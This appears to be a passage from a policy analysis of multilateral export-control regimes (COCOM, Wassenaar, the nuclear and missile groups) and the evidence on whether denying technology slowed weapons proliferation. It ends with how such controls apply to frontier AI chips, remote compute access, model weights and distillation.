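The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, did not last, even though it worked by consensus. The United States and its allies set it up in Paris at the start of the Cold War to keep weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. It eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Like the nuclear and missile groups, it was informal, kept lists of controlled items and required unanimous decisions. It was much stricter, though, because a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed every other member's approval.

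COCOM's rules eroded too. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and lied about what they were to get the export licences. From the mid-1980s the members let China buy more than the Soviet Union could, because they saw China as a counterweight to Moscow. The United States later gave much the same reason for making an exception for India.

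COCOM's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994 because the enemy it was set up against was gone, not because of either problem. The communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen, the Soviet Union had broken up, and the West was trying to help Russia reform its economy. It made little sense to embargo Russia while aiding it, and Russian leaders resented being on the list. Western companies also wanted the new markets. *Multilateral export controls* (Salazar 2024) notes that COCOM's members had already agreed in 1992 to open participation to their former opponents.

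The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996, with Russia among the founders. In the two years between the two groups, the former COCOM members kept many of their controls in national law but had no committee to coordinate them. The new group had no single target and no veto over individual sales. Its members agreed on lists and exchanged information, and each government decided for itself what to license.

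| | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To deny technology to a rival bloc | To stop more states from getting nuclear weapons | To prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms |
| Russia's place | Target, as the Soviet Union | Founder, as the Soviet Union | Founder, now often an obstacle |
| Veto over another member's sale | Yes | No | No |
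| Effect of better East–West relations | Removed its purpose | Helped members agree on stricter rules | Made the group possible |
| Effect of worse relations | Strengthened the case for it | Makes new rules harder, but leaves a shared interest | Blocks many new controls |

A bloc aimed at a rival can write strict rules because the rival has no vote, but its purpose depends on the rivalry. Rivals acting together against third parties agree to less, and each tends to protect its own friends, as Russia did with India and China with Pakistan. But their common purpose can survive a change in their relations. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more nuclear states during the Cold War, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no need to close when the Cold War ended. Wassenaar is in the weakest position of the three because its members kept much of COCOM's subject matter but gave COCOM's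 main target a veto.

### Acting in smaller groups

Some governments now want to recover the advantages of a bloc. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks between the United States and its allies about a "Wassenaar minus one". In January 2024, American and European officials had discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. Because the regime works by consensus, Russia could presumably veto its own removal.

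When Wassenaar members have discussed controlling an item but failed to agree, governments have mostly written the control into their own laws at about the same time as each other. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states did this, and that the European Union followed in 2025. Mondaq's *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies* describes like-minded countries acting together so that their exporters face similar rules. National controls can also go further than Wassenaar members would agree to. The United States expanded its controls on advanced computing and chip-making equipment in December 2024, and according to the article, such sweeping restrictions were unlikely to have passed by consensus.

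These parallel controls still depend on Wassenaar to some extent. Its technical experts, including Russians, often define an item before the smaller group adopts it. Many governments outside the regimes now base their own controls on the regimes' lists, and they may be less willing to copy a list that a few allies wrote than one that 42 states agreed on.

The larger difficulty is supply from countries that have not adopted the controls. After the invasion of Ukraine, SIPRI found indications that Russia was still obtaining many restricted items through such countries. COCOM faced the same problem with neutral countries in Europe, and pressed several of them to stop re-exporting listed goods. Today's smaller groups would have to press many more countries, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which make or trade far more of these goods than the Cold War neutrals did.

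## Whether denial slowed the spread of weapons

The nuclear and missile regimes have survived, and their members still apply most of the rules, but this does not show that the regimes kept weapons from anyone. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the suppliers had sold freely, so researchers instead study cases such as states that received help, programmes that went ahead without it, and countries that gave up.

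Refusing to sell can prevent a state from getting a weapon, delay the weapon, or make it more expensive. Each effect needs its own evidence. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 show that denial did not prevent a Pakistani bomb, but not whether Pakistan would have had one years earlier if it could have bought whatever it wanted.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppliers refuse most often when they suspect a weapons programme, and the governments they suspect are usually the most determined to get weapons. A simple count would probably show that states facing many refusals get weapons more often than states facing none, even if the refusals slowed them down. Comparing states that received help with those that did not has the opposite bias and makes denial look more effective than it is, because suppliers willing to share bomb technology tend to choose friendly states that badly want it.

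The evidence is limited because the regimes keep denial notices confidential and only ten states, including South Africa, have ever built nuclear weapons.

Old forecasts are a poor way to judge whether export controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But American defence guarantees, the NPT or a bad forecast could explain the difference as easily as export controls could.

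### What happened when suppliers helped

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines the cases in which suppliers shared the technology that the nuclear rules guard most closely. It defines sensitive assistance as helping a state design or build a nuclear weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. The definition excludes reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles. Twelve states first received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997.

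Kroenig's data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. His statistical model estimates the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and trade. States that had received sensitive assistance were about eight times as likely to acquire weapons as similar states that had not (an increase of 711 per cent). Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, recipients were about four times as likely (an increase of 338 per cent). When Kroenig compared recipients only with the non-recipients most like them, they were about thirteen times as likely.

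The size of the effect is very uncertain. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 times for all states, and 1.1 to 17 times for those with programmes. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Removing any two of these three from the data makes the effect statistically insignificant. Kroenig reports this in a footnote and reasonably finds it unsurprising, since only one aided success then remains, but it means the estimate depends on three cases.

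Those histories are persuasive on their own. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Israel was able to assemble its first weapon by 1967. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and enrichment technology in the 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was running. Iraq had much less help. Between 1981 and 1991 it spent billions of dollars without building a bomb. It tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods, and settled on electromagnetic separation after those failed.

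But the effect of denial can't be inferred directly from the effect of help. Six of the nine states, including India and South Africa, got their weapons without sensitive assistance as the study defines it, and eight of the twelve states that received such assistance had no nuclear weapons when the article appeared. Basic industrial capacity, defined as domestic steel production and more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, mattered more than foreign help and multiplied the yearly chance of getting nuclear weapons by about 31. The ratio for help also fell from eight to four among states with programmes, which suggests that part of the effect reflects which states wanted the bomb.

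Even deciding whether a state was refused help can be difficult. Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that failed to get the bomb because suppliers refused to help it, and the Soviet Union and China did refuse. But his article also lists Egypt as a recipient of French help with reprocessing from 1980.

### How delay can become prevention

A programme that takes longer has more time to lose its purpose. Suppose a government that wants the bomb has a chance *h* of getting it in any year, and a chance *q* of giving up because a rival has collapsed, the leader has fallen or an ally has offered protection. Its chance of ever getting the bomb is then roughly

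*h* ÷ (*h* + *q*)

If *h* is 3 per cent without help, it is about 13 per cent with help, using Kroenig's ratio for states with programmes. The 3 per cent and the two values of *q* in the table are invented.

| Government | Chance of giving up each year | Ever gets the bomb, with help | Ever gets the bomb, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 5% | 72% | 38% |
| Determined | 1% | 93% | 75% |

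Refusing help lowers the wavering government's chance of getting a weapon by about 35 percentage points, but the determined government's by only 18. So even when a change of government directly causes a state to abandon its programme, denial can still have contributed, because with foreign help the state might have had its weapon before the government changed.

The formula assumes that refusals do not affect the chance that a state gives up its programme. Refusals could raise that chance by exhausting the programme's budget, or lower it by making the programme a matter of national pride.

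### Do civilian reactors lead to bombs?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) argues that nuclear exports other than enrichment and reprocessing plants are also dangerous. It finds that even training nuclear scientists or providing research and power reactors makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann reasons that trained people and working facilities make a weapons programme look cheaper, so a government may start one over a threat it would otherwise have tolerated.

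A single threat could also explain both the cooperation and the later interest in weapons. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds that suppliers acted largely for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally. Such allies often have dangerous neighbours. Kroenig tested the effect of foreign help with building reactors separately and found that recipients were if anything less likely to acquire weapons, perhaps because they valued the civilian trade.

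*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) covers only power reactors. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a nuclear energy programme and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons after 1954, only five had begun building a power reactor beforehand, and only Argentina had one in operation.

From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (about four starts in 780 country-years), compared with 0.20 per cent in other countries (eleven in 5,418). The difference appears to support Fuhrmann, but it reverses when only operating reactors are counted, to 0.17 per cent against 0.25. Miller then ran nine regressions with different measures and controls. Seven gave a negative estimate, and none was statistically significant. With so few starts,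 these tests could easily miss a moderate effect.

The two findings can be partly reconciled because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Research reactors and training could encourage weapons programmes even if power stations do not. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch, 2014) is consistent with this. It found that a nuclear-armed or nuclear-seeking rival and prior experience with reactors had the greatest effect on whether a state started a weapons programme. Pakistan's experience began with a reactor that started up in 1965, seven years before the country's first power station.

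Miller gives suppliers a good deal of credit for the weak link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A country with power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and it has more to lose from sanctions because it depends on imported fuel and equipment. In 2017, eleven of the twelve countries that made fuel for the most common type of reactor belonged to the NSG. In the 1970s the United States also wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. All five had justified the purchases as part of an energy programme.

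The finding suggests that selling reactors under inspection can restrain a buyer more than refusing to sell them. It does not show that unrestricted sales would have been harmless, since suppliers attached conditions for most of the period. Refusals also rarely cut a country off completely. Of the five countries that Washington tried to keep from getting sensitive technology, all except South Korea appear on Kroenig's list of states that received some.

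### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Controls on enrichment technology work only if a state cannot easily build a plant by itself. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state now can. Kemp contends that a state can build a basic 1960s centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. The evidence comes from the histories of centrifuge development in twenty countries and from formerly secret American and British studies.

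*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge with a small centrifuge plant. Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

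Gernot Zippe was an engineer who had helped the Soviet Union develop a simple centrifuge. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to reproduce the work at the University of Virginia from 1958. The commission then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop the design, in a study meant partly to find out how easily other countries could do the same. By Kemp's account, a team of no more than 15 people succeeded within 15 months.

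That experiment probably makes the task look too easy, because Union Carbide had been enriching uranium at Oak Ridge for years. Building a working centrifuge is also much easier than building a working plant. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium enough for a basic bomb, and producing that much takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A simple centrifuge does about one unit a year, so a plant needs some 5,000 of them running reliably to produce enough for one bomb a year.

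Governments that wanted nuclear weapons have also kept importing the technology. *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) concludes that illicit purchases were crucial to the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Pakistan, the only state whose first bombs used uranium from centrifuges, relied on imported designs and components. Kemp could answer that these states imported because it was quicker, and that most countries able to build centrifuges unaided did not want a bomb. That is plausible, but if importing is quicker, refusing to sell still delays a weapons programme.

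Before Kemp's article appeared, Alexander Montgomery had noted in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) that Iran, North Korea and Libya had made only limited progress despite access to supply networks. This suggests that much of the necessary skill comes from experience, which a seller cannot supply. It is evidence against both the idea that centrifuges are easy to build and the idea that a network like Khan's can simply provide a state with the bomb.

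Kemp's argument does not require suppliers to abolish their controls. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes the conclusion as a rebalancing, with less reliance on restricting supply and more effort to influence what governments want. Export controls also help expose weapons programs. Centrifuge plants are hard to detect, but intelligence services can find foreign purchases, as they did with the shipment of centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. A state that builds everything at home has no such purchases to find.

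### Counting ballistic missiles

The evidence on missiles consists mainly of counts and case histories. The University of Pennsylvania paper *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Knox, 2017) compiles data on all the ballistic missiles that countries possessed as of May 2017 and traces their spread over time, globally and by region. The paper concludes that the regime slowed their spread and kept new missile powers to relatively basic models. It also finds serious weaknesses in the regime, including the absence of Middle Eastern members and violations by its own members.

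A slower spread after 1987 was likely whether or not the regime worked. The Soviet Union, which had supplied Scud missiles to much of the Middle East and eastern Europe, broke up four years after the regime began, and several wars and rivalries ended at about the same time. Knox's second result, that new missile powers have fairly simple missiles, is better evidence that export controls had an effect, because guidance systems and advanced engines are harder to copy than an old Soviet rocket. But new programmes start with simple missiles, which could also explain the result.

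Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, reports that ten states then had both weapons of mass destruction and missiles above the regime's threshold: the nine nuclear powers and Syria, which had chemical weapons. A few others had such missiles but no weapons of mass destruction, and the great majority of states had neither. Spector credits the regime with many successes but adds that outside events helped in nearly all of them. On this view, the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when a new government or the end of a conflict created an opening.

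One item on the list is doubtful for a different reason. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, but Sidhu, in Arms Control Today, lists shipments of both missiles to Pakistan in the early 1990s among the regime's failures.

### Condor II, South Africa and Taiwan

Sidhu examined the cases usually cited as successes and found that the technology embargo was only a contributing factor in even the strongest of them. The three partners in the Condor II missile project left for different reasons. Argentina had a new civilian leadership, little money and American offers of technology. Egypt received about $2 billion a year in American aid, had made peace with Israel, and was turning to diplomacy to challenge Israel's weapons. Iraq left to build its own missiles, and stopped only after a war and years of UN inspections.

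South Africa gave up its large rockets as apartheid ended and the wars on its borders wound down. The limits of denial are even clearer in the nuclear case, where an embargo did not stop the country from building weapons. Its leaders dismantled them when they no longer saw a use for them and wanted to end the country's isolation. Suppliers' refusals had made that isolation more damaging, so they may have encouraged the decision, but only together with trade sanctions and political change at home.

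Taiwan is a better test because its rivalry with China never ended. In 1990, it abandoned a satellite launcher that could have served as a missile, though it still had strong military reasons to keep it. It probably did so under pressure from the United States, on which it depended for arms and protection. An ordinary supplier refusing to sell parts would have had much less influence. Taiwan then developed sophisticated cruise missiles, so American pressure stopped it from pursuing one type of missile without ending its interest in long-range weapons.

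| Programme | Pressure from suppliers | Other causes | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor II, Argentina | American pressure and offers of technology | Civilian government; shortage of money | Membership of the missile regime |
| Condor II, Egypt | American pressure | Aid from Washington; peace with Israel | More reliance on diplomacy |
| Condor II, Iraq | Partial, with many Western firms still selling | None that reduced its interest | Its own missiles, until war and inspections |
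| South Africa's rockets | Embargo and sanctions | End of apartheid and of regional wars | Membership of both regimes |
| Taiwan's launcher | Pressure from its protector | None obvious, since the rivalry continued | Cruise missiles |

In these cases the rivalry or the government usually changed at about the time pressure increased, so nobody can separate their effects. Taiwan's case suggests that pressure can work even when neither changes, but only if it comes from a state the target cannot do without. Iraq's case suggests that ending a joint project achieves little if one partner still wants the weapon.

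### Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

The failures have more in common. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all had hostile neighbours or feared the United States, and each found suppliers that ignored the rules or knew how to get round them. Spector calls the growth of missile forces in these three countries, India and Israel the regime's most serious setback. Iran also wanted missiles as a substitute for combat aircraft, which it could not reliably buy, so refusing to sell it fighters may have made missiles more attractive.

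China promised to halt its missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, yet Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology to several countries. American officials have generally blamed weak enforcement more than deliberate policy, although Spector thinks the long record leaves that explanation open to question. Members of the regime also failed to control their own companies. According to Sidhu, Iraq's 2002 account of its weapons programmes to the Security Council named nine American, seven British and one French company as suppliers of missile technology. Insofar as these cases reflect poor enforcement, they are weak evidence about what strict denial would have achieved.

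Denial changed how Pakistan built its bomb but had far less effect on when it built the first one. France withdrew from a contract for a reprocessing plant in 1978 under American pressure, and Pakistan did not begin making plutonium for weapons until about twenty years later. But Pakistan was already working on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and it first produced highly enriched uranium that way in 1983.

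A nuclear weapons programme may be slow because its government chose to slow it, rather than because suppliers denied it technology. Koch found that whether governments sped up their programmes depended much less on outside threats than on domestic institutions. Governments with independent nuclear agencies were more likely to accelerate, and those with weak civilian control of the military were less likely to. Pakistan sped up its programme in 1975 and 1977, then slowed it in 1989 because its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack, and possibly because they wanted to reassure Washington. Attributing the whole interval between the programme's start in 1972 and the 1998 tests to denial would therefore overstate its effect, since Pakistan chose to hold back for some of those years.

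Nuclear export controls seem to have mattered least in North Korea. Miller reports that the country secretly built a reactor for producing plutonium in the 1980s, and that in 1992 the IAEA concluded it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Pakistan began giving it sensitive nuclear help only in 1997. That help provided a second route to the bomb, through enrichment, but the plutonium route did not depend on it.

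### Which kinds of state denial affects

Higher cost is the most plausible of the three effects but the least measured. A state that cannot buy openly has to pay middlemen, set up front companies and accept worse parts. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, concluded that traditional non-proliferation measures have little effect on sales by newer suppliers such as North Korea, but may sometimes slow a programme or raise its financial or political cost. Nobody seems to have worked out how much more a refused state pays. It can't be calculated by comparing the billions Iraq spent with Kemp's $20 million estimate, because Iraq pursued several methods at once and Kemp was pricing one efficient plant.

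Extra cost matters most to a government that is unsure whether it wants the weapon. A government that believes its survival is at stake may be willing to pay even a large increase.

| Kind of state | Likely effect of denial | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong industry, little wish for weapons | Very little, since it could build them anyway | Japan, Germany |
| Wavering, or dependent on American protection | Can contribute to prevention, with pressure or political change | Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan |
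| Determined, with capable industry | Delay to particular components; higher cost | India |
| Determined, with suppliers outside the rules | Higher cost and uncertain delay, but not prevention | Pakistan, Iran's missile programme |

The evidence that denial caused delay is strongest where engineers tried to build a specific item that a supplier had withheld. India's rocket engine, for example, probably arrived about a decade late. The evidence is much weaker for whole weapons, because a state refused one component can switch to another design. There is some evidence that denial stopped wavering states from acquiring weapons, but the statistical studies cannot separate its effect from that of the American pressure and protection that usually came with it, as in South Korea.

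### Did refusals push states to build at home?

Sidhu argues that the missile regime gave some programmes a justification they would otherwise have lacked. India's official reasons for its missile programme included making key components at home "to reduce the vulnerability of major programs" to embargoes. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested missiles in the years after the regime's launch in 1987, and Sidhu interprets these tests as partly a response to it.

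The timing does not support the stronger form of this claim. India began its missile programme in 1983 and first tested the Prithvi, a short-range ballistic missile, in February 1988. The regime had become public only ten months earlier, which is too little time to develop such a missile. The regime may have affected when these governments tested and how they justified the expense, but most of the programmes were already well under way.

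Refusals more clearly led states already committed to a technology to develop it themselves. ISRO had planned to import its cryogenic engine but reproduced it instead, and Iraq began developing its own missiles after the Condor project. Once a state can build the technology itself, suppliers have less to withhold, and the state can become an exporter. Sidhu blames the regime for helping to produce a second tier of missile suppliers in this way.

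But sales can also lead to domestic development. Knox lists this tendency of missile transfers among the regime's problems, and North Korea became an exporter by copying imported Scuds. Even the sale that India lost would have led to production at home, since the contract included the technology to make the engine.

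## What suppliers of frontier AI could withhold

When Russia withdrew the know-how for India's rocket engine, it still delivered finished stages, so India could launch satellites while it learned to build its own stages. Suppliers of artificial intelligence have more ways to divide what they sell. They can export the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, remote use of chips, a finished model, or only the model's answers.

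Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until it performs well. Training takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes many more chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 needed. Several governments have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for giving a model extra scrutiny.

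AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The closest thing is a set of American export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which began in October 2022. Several allies have since added controls of their own.

### Chip-making equipment

Very few companies can supply the machines, materials and software for making advanced chips. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Almost all of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

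Such a machine is hard to move in secret. It is large and expensive, and its maker usually installs it and keeps sending engineers and spare parts. The supplier cannot easily take it back, but can make it less useful by ending that service.

China already has a substitute for the finished product, since Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, but it cannot make them in large numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes this mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It estimates that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total output:

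2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would therefore produce about half a per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 per cent as much in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its own supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only 11 per cent. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing process by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

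These are forecasts, and Kemp's history of centrifuges shows that experts can overestimate how hard it is to copy a technology. But China has invested heavily in chips for years and still depends on an older process than the leading manufacturers use.

### Advanced chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. With so few producers, an exporting government can easily find out how many chips leave the factory. Tracking them afterwards is harder because they are small, valuable and usable in any suitable data centre.

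American policy on these chips has changed repeatedly. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 the United States moved some sales to China, including those of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The missile regime applies the same two standards to its Category I and Category II items respectively. The American rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the exporter to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. China's shortage therefore depends on American licensing as well as on what Huawei can make.

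Smuggling also reduces the shortage, though by an uncertain amount. In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found the diversion of chips to be small. American officials have since become more worried. In November 2026 they began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule covers Brazil even though it belongs to both supplier regimes, but largely spares American companies operating in the five countries.

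Particular companies also face accusations. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to build its model Kimi K3. Neither the allegation nor the list of five countries indicates how many chips have been diverted, and the number matters because a few hundred smuggled chips would help a university laboratory, but a frontier developer needs tens of thousands.

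A supplier cannot recall a chip it has sold, but the chip soon loses much of its value. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a stock of chips that matches the largest data centre today would have less than a third of the capacity of the largest one a year from now. A country that stockpiled chips before an embargo would therefore fall behind quickly, whereas plutonium keeps its military value for decades.

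Large data centres are about as conspicuous as reactors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to reconstruct the growth of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the number of cooling towers, the movement of their fans and the cars parked outside. It estimates that in August 2026 the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement.

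Horinger, one of China's largest data centres, has about as much capacity as the world's largest had in August 2024, roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, which puts it about two years behind. At one doubling every seven months, the largest site would have had about 860,000 by August 2026, more than ten times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling at the same pace, Horinger will then have less than 3 per cent of it.

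China's models are not two years behind, however. Yu reports that Kimi K3 drew attention in July 2026 for approaching the performance of leading American systems, despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. One reason is that Chinese developers have had access to chips outside China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, but it counted machines by location, which does not show who was using them.

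### Remote access to data centres

A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by sending its data and instructions over the internet and downloading the result. Until November 2026, American rules restricted the shipment of advanced chips to Chinese companies but left those companies largely free to rent the same chips elsewhere. Such chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed has come under suspicion of selling this kind of access to Chinese firms.

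A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, added up across all the chips that serve such customers.

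Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 carries out about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Suppose each of those chips sustains 400 trillion operations per second during training, which is a realistic rate. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

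10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds

or more than ten years. A Chinese bank could stay under the limit and still run a customer-service model abroad, but a developer could not train a frontier model. Horinger, at the same rate, would finish in about five weeks. In practice it would probably take longer, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. So the rule does not stop China from training a model of a size that counted as frontier two years ago. It makes it harder to keep up with the frontier as it moves.

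A developer might try to divide its work among many data centres, each below the limit. The rule adds together sites that operate as a single network, but enforcing this requires knowing who the customers are. The operator can see how many chips a customer uses but may not know who owns the shell company paying for them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without systematic checks on customers, the American government cannot know how China is using computing power.

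Remote access is the easiest input to take away, because the chips never leave the operator's building. A US rule gives data centres that already served Chinese companies above its limit 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It affected new business sooner. In the week the rule was announced, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

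The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If that is right, three releases would take at least three years instead of a year and a half. Cornelißen adds that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 in November, then aimed for the end of the year, and may have to wait until 2027.

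These figures are predictions from unnamed insiders. ISRO's forecasts for its rocket engine were wrong by many years, and a company lobbying against a rule has a reason to exaggerate the harm. But the shortage behind the predictions is real. In July, four months before the rule, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

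A company that is denied chips can turn to Chinese ones, though they are slower and less reliable. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train them. A company can therefore switch immediately on a small scale, but Huawei's limited production makes it hard to switch on a large scale.

### Model weights

Once a developer has trained a model, its weights are an ordinary computer file. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion of them fills a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes

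8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the developer may not notice a theft, because it still has the original.

The United States briefly tried to restrict exports of model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that required a licence to export a model's weights if its developer kept them private and training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for weights.

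Control of closed weights therefore depends mainly on each company's defences against theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. A state's intelligence service would be harder to stop. Government export officials can do little to prevent theft, because they work through licence applications.

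Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download and run. They include Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and, for some of its models, OpenAI in the United States. A developer can stop offering the weights, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made.

To withhold open-weight models, a supplier group would need at least China, France and the United States as members, and they would have to agree before the next release. China has little reason to join such a group while the United States keeps chips from China.

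A state that has the weights is still not self-sufficient. It needs chips to run the model for millions of users, which Moonshot itself could not do in July. The weights also do not reveal the training data or methods, so a state that relies on others' releases gets new capabilities only when someone else publishes them.

### Outputs as training material

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than working out the answers from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750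 examples in two languages and used them to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

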